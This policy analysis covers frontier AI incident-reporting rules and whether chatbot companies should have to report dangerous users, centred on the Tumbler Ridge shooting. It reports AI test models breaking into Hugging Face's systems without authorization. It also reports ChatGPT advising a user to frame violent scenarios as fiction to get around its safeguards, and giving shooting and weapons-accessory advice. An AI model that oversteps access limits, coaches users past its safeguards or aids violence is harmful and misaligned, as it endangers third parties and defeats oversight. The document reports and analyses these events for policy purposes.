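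In 2025, OpenAI wanted federal preemption of state frontier laws in return for voluntary cooperation. Its June 2026 blueprint instead asked Congress to preempt those laws once a comprehensive federal framework was in place. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the Institute for Security and Technology's commentary on the blueprint, warns that Congress can displace state laws quickly, while test methods and qualified assessors will take years to develop. If preemption came first, the state duties would disappear before anything replaced them.

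The White House issued another executive order the day before the blueprint appeared. The order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release, and it disclaimed any licensing requirement, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). Less than two weeks later, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. Companies therefore had reason to doubt how voluntary their cooperation was. Even so, the framework covered access before release and did not require anyone to report incidents afterward.

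### OpenAI's change of position

In July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No rule required OpenAI to disclose the incident. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI revealed it itself, and that Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar incidents within days. Voluntary disclosure worked in these cases, but the public cannot know whether other developers had incidents and kept quiet.

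California officials confirmed that the incident fell below SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Wiener blamed Newsom's decision to veto SB 1047 and sign a narrower law. In November, *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al. 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, concluded that California still needs to ensure that enough information about serious incidents reaches the government.

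OpenAI's June blueprint would not have covered the incident either, because it called for reports of critical safety incidents "involving deployed models" and these models were still being tested. On 21 August the company asked California to extend SB 53 to models in training or evaluation and to make developers monitor them for serious incidents. On 9 September Lehane (2026) went further in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, asking Congress for mandatory national rules and writing that AI-accelerated development "demands more than voluntary commitments".

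The incident that OpenAI's proposal defines most precisely is much like OpenAI's own. A developer would have to send prompt written notice to the affected parties if, during development or evaluation, its model got around another organization's security controls without authorization and materially accessed, altered or destroyed that organization's protected systems or confidential information. That notice would be useful to Hugging Face, but the proposal does not say that an agency must receive a copy, so officials could still learn of a break-in from the news.

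OpenAI also supports federal reporting of "other serious AI incidents", but says it is still working out which ones and what the rules should require. Its September statement does not specify how many days count as "prompt" notice, who in the federal government would receive reports, or whether plaintiffs could use them in court. The slightly more detailed June blueprint would cover dangerous behavior by deployed models and unauthorized access to sensitive weights, apparently without the state laws' requirement that someone be injured. It also calls for enforceable consequences when companies fail to report.

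Accounts of OpenAI's earlier stance on SB 53 conflict. Lehane writes that the company "has supported" the bill, while Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that it lobbied against the bill in 2025 and Constantin writes that it "once fought" the law. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, accused OpenAI of using intimidation to undermine the bill, according to Fortune's *A 3-person policy non-profit that worked on California's AI safety law* (2025). A Project Liberty newsletter says instead that most industry executives stayed neutral.

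The best evidence is OpenAI's own letter to Newsom from August 2025. It asks California to treat developers as compliant if they sign the EU code or a safety agreement with a federal agency such as CAISI, but it does not call for the defeat of SB 53. OpenAI had already committed to both, so the change would have exempted it from the state's requirements. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* quotes the policy researcher Miles Brundage, who suspected that the real aim was to "make the number of bills go down". OpenAI seems to have tried to weaken the bill's effect on itself in 2025 and later come to support the law.

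Some critics also distrust the new position. Darren Kimura, who runs the AI control company AI Squared, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the added requirements could become a "moat" protecting established developers from smaller ones, though he also thought they might be necessary. OpenAI had similarly warned in 2025 that early-stage teams often cannot absorb compliance costs. In September 2026 it replied that the rules should apply only to the "handful of well-resourced laboratories" building the most capable models, and that public standards would reduce the concentration of power by replacing rules those laboratories now write for themselves.

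Kimura's criticism is stronger against monitoring than against reporting. Monitoring every training run takes engineers and computing power, which a new competitor may struggle to afford. Notifying a company that a model has entered its systems takes little work. Most startups would also never train a model large enough to fall under the rule.

### Where the other developers stand

Google has also moved toward binding rules, though it wants a different kind of regulator. Its *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (June 2026) proposes a frontier AI regulatory organization that developers would fund and a federal agency would oversee. The paper compares this organization to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which writes and enforces rules for stockbrokers. The board would include independent directors and industry representatives, and companies would submit audit reports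 to the organization confidentially.

Google says it has supported state laws requiring incident reporting, and it wants one national framework that includes such reporting. But its proposal does not define a reportable incident, set a deadline or specify who would receive the report. An industry-funded body could pay enough to hire people who understand the reports. But the companies it scrutinizes would have a say in running it, so the overseeing agency would need to see serious incidents for itself.

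Anthropic supported a reporting duty before OpenAI made its request to Congress. It endorsed SB 53 before the bill became law in September 2025, and in April 2026 it supported Illinois SB 3261, including the bill's incident reporting system.

Meta and Microsoft appear not to have published a comparable position on mandatory incident reporting. Microsoft agreed in May 2026 to let CAISI test its models before release, and Meta disclosed its own model's break-in that summer. Both companies have shared some information voluntarily, but this doesn't show whether they would accept a law requiring it.

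## Whether companies should have to report users they suspect of planning harm

The state frontier AI laws, Representative Moran's bill and OpenAI's proposals all concern what models do, so companies could still choose whether to tell the police about a user who describes plans for a shooting.

The main argument for requiring companies to report is that the company may be the only one that sees the warning. People sometimes tell a chatbot things they would not tell a parent or a doctor, and the police cannot ask for a conversation they do not know about. If the company's staff read the conversation and decide not to act, nobody else can decide whether to act on it.

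The company also sets its own threshold for calling the police, and no authority reviews it. In *Closing the Reporting Gap*, a piece for a University of Minnesota law journal, Van Dort argues that this leaves the public "vulnerable to the whims of providers" and puts companies in a difficult position.

A common legal threshold could therefore help the companies. If they all had to report the same things, none would lose privacy-minded customers to a rival that reported less. A company that followed the rule could also cite it in court if a victim or a wrongly reported user sued.

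### Tumbler Ridge

In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system flagged the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, who lived in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Human reviewers then considered whether she had broken the company's rules and whether to refer her to the police, but the company did not contact them. OpenAI's vice president of global policy later told Canada's AI minister in a letter that the company had banned the account but "did not identify credible and imminent planning", its threshold for a referral (O'Leary 2026).

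On 10 February 2026, Van Rootselaar, who was 18, killed her mother and 11-year-old brother. According to The New York Times (2026), she then killed five students and an educational assistant at the town's secondary school before killing herself.

OpenAI had already arranged to meet British Columbia officials the day after the shooting. The province says the company did not mention the account at that meeting and asked for a police contact a day later, according to The Canadian Press' *No mention of concerns from OpenAI day after Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026). Once Van Rootselaar's name was public, OpenAI found that she had opened a second account, which its system for catching banned users had missed. It reported that account to the police too.

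Canadian ministers summoned OpenAI's leaders to Ottawa on 24 February, and O'Leary's letter followed two days later. The company promised to:

- keep improving its criteria for referrals, with advice from the Canadian government and experts
- set up direct contacts with Canadian police
- get better at detecting banned users who return
- regularly review the thresholds its automated systems use
- direct distressed users to local help.

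O'Leary also wrote that OpenAI had loosened its criteria some months earlier, so that it could refer a user to the police who had not discussed the target, means and timing of an attack. Under the criteria in place by early 2026, it would have referred the account it banned in June 2025 without a referral. This is probably the best evidence for a public threshold, because the same conversations would have been handled differently after a private company revised an internal policy.

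In April, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he was "deeply sorry" that the company had not alerted the police (Turki, 2026, *OpenAI apologizes for not reporting Canada mass shooter*).

Other claims about the case are still allegations. Victims' families filed seven lawsuits in April, survivors filed 30 more in September, and British Columbia filed its own in San Francisco on 21 September. The province alleges that OpenAI's review team recommended telling the police and that the company's leaders refused, according to Weichel (2026), in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*. No court has tested that allegation. OpenAI has asked for dozens of the earlier claims to be dismissed, arguing that the cases belong in British Columbia. A dismissal on that ground would not settle whether the company should have called the police.

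In September the magazine Mother Jones reported that ChatGPT had vividly described to her how effective a shotgun would be in a classroom. The chatbot had also advised her to get around its safeguards by presenting violent scenarios as fiction, according to The Canadian Press' *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports* (2026). Joveski's *Report alleges ChatGPT gave Tumbler Ridge advice on making 3D-printed weapons* (2026) describes a November media report alleging that it also advised her on assembling 3D-printed weapons accessories. British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, says OpenAI has refused to give the province the chat history, which makes these accounts hard to check.

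Joveski places the violent exchanges in the months before the attack, so some of them may have taken place on the second account. A duty to report what a company knows would have covered the account that staff reviewed in June 2025, but not the second, which OpenAI says it found only after the shooting.

A report might not have prevented the attack. Diab, a law professor at Thompson Rivers University, writes in *Should AI Companies Be Compelled to Report Violent Threats?* that police had already answered several mental health calls at the home and seized guns there, which they returned after the lawful owner petitioned for them. Doctors had also hospitalized Van Rootselaar involuntarily more than once. Diab concludes that the professionals closest to her already knew much more about the risk than OpenAI did. But that could also be a reason to report, because officers who knew about the guns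 and the hospital stays were much better placed than OpenAI's reviewers to judge what the chats meant.

### Canada's Bill C-34

The Canadian government introduced Bill C-34 in June 2026. The bill would require AI chatbot companies to act responsibly, including by reducing the risk that a chatbot produces harmful content and by having crisis protocols for conversations about self-harm, suicide or violence. It would not require them to report violent content to the police, although British Columbia had asked for that. Niki Sharma, the province's attorney general, said the federal culture minister had told her that the government wanted to set out companies' reporting responsibilities in guidelines instead (The Canadian Press, *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says*, 2026).

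The bill would create a Digital Safety Commission that could issue guidance on when companies should contact law enforcement, and companies that broke the law could face penalties of up to C$20 million or 5% of global revenue, whichever is greater, according to GALA's *New digital safety regime raises the bar for social media platforms*. Companies could defend themselves by showing that they had taken proper care. Ignoring the guidance would presumably make that defense harder, so the guidance might work much like a duty even if it were not formally binding.

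*Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?* (Geist, 2026) reports that, as of 5 November 2026, the bill was before a House of Commons committee, which planned at least 16 hours of hearings starting the week of 16 November. Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, also quotes an opposition member who said the government estimates that the commission would need 12 to 18 months or more to start issuing rules or guidance. Canadian companies and police are therefore unlikely to have an official threshold before 2028.

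Sharma also wants changes to the Criminal Code to hold AI companies accountable. The federal justice minister's office replied that criminal law already applies to them, and Diab agrees that existing offences and C-34 would together be enough.

### The objections to a duty

Canadian law already requires doctors to report suspected child abuse and banks to report suspicious transactions. Diab argues that AI companies differ because they would have to predict what people will do from what they type. A professional who assesses threats also considers psychiatric and criminal history and access to weapons. A company usually sees only the chat, and many people who write about violence are working on a crime novel, playing a game or venting. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) likewise notes that users discuss violence in fictional, historical, political and personal contexts.

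This is a strong objection to making companies decide who is dangerous, but a weaker one to making them pass on a warning. A company could report to an independent body with trained assessors, much as Canadian banks report to a financial intelligence agency that decides what to send to the police. Van Dort proposes something similar for the United States. Diab accepts that such a body could reduce over-reporting, but objects that companies would still have to scan millions of private conversations.

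OpenAI was already scanning conversations when it found Van Rootselaar's account. A duty to report threats a company has found need not require it to scan more, although a duty to detect them would. The Epoch Times opinion piece *Bill C-34’s AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk* warns that unclear obligations backed by heavy fines will make companies overcautious. A narrow duty that penalizes only knowingly withholding a report would reduce that pressure, but any penalty for failing to report can also give companies a reason not to look for threats.

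Over-reporting is harder to avoid. A company that can be fined heavily for staying silent, but not for reporting an innocent person, will report doubtful cases. Diab points out that police already struggle with the volume of digital evidence. They would also have to investigate each case to find the context that the company lacked. Mistakes also hurt people. OpenAI told BetaKit (*OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy*) that "overenforcement" can distress young people and their families, and Van Dort acknowledges that an unexpected police visit can escalate into serious harm.

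Finally, people may stop confiding in chatbots if they think the police could read what they write. Some of them would have frightening thoughts but no plan to act on them, and a chatbot might have directed them to help. Geist told BetaKit that he saw little difference between monitoring chatbots and having Google monitor and report on people's email. It is plausible that mandatory reporting would discourage people from confiding, but no one seems to have published a measure of how much. OpenAI already tells the public that it reports some users, so a legal duty to report would add to an existing deterrent.

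### How many reports would be wrong

Even a very good automated detector would produce many false alarms. Suppose, for illustration, that a billion people use a chatbot over a year and 1,000 of them are planning violence. A detector that catches 99% of the planners and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else would flag 990 planners and about 1,000,000 innocent people.

Human reviewers then read the flagged conversations and keep 90% of the real cases and 1% of the false ones. That leaves 891 planners and about 10,000 innocent people, so roughly one report in twelve is right.

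The result depends heavily on how cautious the reviewers are:

| What reviewers do | Planners reported | Innocent people reported | Reports that are right | Planners missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep 90% of real cases and 1% of false ones | 891 | About 10,000 | 1 in 12 | 109 |
| Fear fines, and keep 99% and 10% | 980 | About 100,000 | 1 in 103 | 20 |
| Apply a narrow threshold, and keep 50% and 0.01% | 495 | About 100 | 5 in 6 | 505 |

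If fear of fines makes reviewers less selective, the company reports 89 more planners and about 90,000 more innocent people. A narrower threshold, such as a named target and a date, removes nearly all the false reports but misses about half of the planners. OpenAI's 2025 threshold of credible and imminent planning was narrow, and Van Rootselaar's account did not meet it.

Whether one correct report in twelve is acceptable depends on what happens after a report. If an officer checks the name against past calls and gun records, finding one person who is planning an attack justifies eleven unnecessary checks. If armed police go to every address, the mistaken reports do much more harm. The share of correct reports also depends on how many users are planning attacks. If only 100 of the billion users were, about one in 113 reports from the same detector and reviewers would be correct.

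Geist (2026) argued in March that governments should start with a law requiring companies to disclose fully their user safety policies and how they enforce them. Such a law could require each company to publish how many accounts its systems flag and how many it refers to the police, and the police could report how many of those referrals were useful. These figures would help legislators choose a threshold for mandatory reporting, and companies could publish them without identifying anyone. Disclosure alone would not fix a company's poor threshold, but it would let outsiders object before an attack.

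### What US law permits and requires

The Stored Communications Act generally prohibits providers from giving the government the contents of customers' messages. It makes an exception if the provider believes in good faith that "an emergency involving danger of death or serious physical injury" requires disclosure without delay. Congress wrote the Act in 1986, long before chatbots, but Van Dort treats it as covering them. OpenAI's policy uses similar language.

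The exception allows companies to report users but does not require them to. Van Dort finds no US or Canadian law that would have required OpenAI to report Van Rootselaar. A company that is worried about a user but does not yet see an emergency may break the law by sharing the user's messages, so a law requiring reports at a lower threshold would also have to change the exception.

A law that forced companies to search for threats would raise a problem under the Fourth Amendment, which protects people from unreasonable searches by the government. The amendment does not restrict a company that searches its own service for its own reasons. But if a statute ordered the company to search everyone's chats, courts could treat it as the government's agent, searching without a warrant, and a judge could exclude the evidence from a trial. Strong government encouragement can also be enough to make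 a company the government's agent. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the Supreme Court applied the amendment to drug and alcohol tests that federal rules merely authorized railroads to carry out, partly because the government had encouraged the tests and wanted the results.

Federal law on child sexual abuse material avoids this problem by requiring providers to report the material while explicitly not requiring them to monitor users or look for it. A provider that actually knows of such material must report it as soon as reasonably possible to the CyberTipline, run by the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. The center passes reports to the police. A provider with at least 100 million monthly users can be fined up to $850,000 for a first failure to report.

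According to OpenAI's *Trust & transparency*, the company sent the CyberTipline 126,597 reports between January and June 2026, or about 700 a day. The number of users reported was probably lower, because OpenAI can send several reports about the same person. Neither OpenAI nor the other large developers appear to publish how many users they voluntarily refer to the police. OpenAI does publish figures on emergency requests, in which a government asks it for data. It received 28 in the first half of 2026 and ten in the previous six months, and it disclosed data in one of those ten.

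The CyberTipline suggests that a duty to report can work at scale without requiring companies to search for material. The roughly 10,900 reports a year in the basic illustration would be a small fraction of what OpenAI already sends to the CyberTipline, although reports of possible violence would need faster and more careful checks. They would also be harder to judge. An image of child abuse is illegal in itself, but an angry message about a school may be legal, and a reviewer would have to predict whether the person who wrote it will act.

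Van Dort notes that the European Union's Digital Services Act requires large online platforms to promptly inform the authorities when they find content suggesting a serious threat to life or safety. Regulators could test the fear that mandatory reporting leads to over-reporting by publishing how many of these reports proved useful.

### State-backed hacking and weapons

AI companies already disclose some kinds of misuse voluntarily. In February 2026, OpenAI published a report on accounts it had banned, including those of romance scammers and people linked to Chinese law enforcement, according to Reuters' *From dating scams to fake lawyers* (2026). One user had asked ChatGPT to help plan an online campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister, and the model refused, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026). In November 2025, Anthropic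 disclosed that hackers it linked to the Chinese state had used its Claude model to try to break into about 30 organizations. The company said it had banned the accounts, notified victims and worked with the authorities.

The objections to reporting violent talk are weaker for hacking. A company that catches a hacker using its model to break into a network has evidence of what they are doing, so it has much less to predict. It may also be able to link several accounts and match their methods to known attacks. The reports would go to specialist agencies instead of local police, and few people confide in a chatbot about writing malware.

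Weapons are a harder case, because a vaccine researcher and a terrorist might ask the same question about a virus. But far fewer people ask detailed questions about growing dangerous viruses than talk about violence, so fewer innocent people would be reported by mistake. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a million people ask such questions and 100 of them want a weapon. The detector and reviewers from the basic illustration would report 89 of the 100 and only about ten innocent people, so about nine in ten reports would be correct.

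A duty to tell a security agency about confirmed state-backed hacking or a serious attempt to obtain weapons instructions is easier to justify than a duty to report violent talk, provided legitimate researchers are protected. Protecting them would be the main difficulty, perhaps met by letting companies verify who they are before deciding whether to report. The duty would add little work for companies that already alert the authorities, and it would also cover those that do not.
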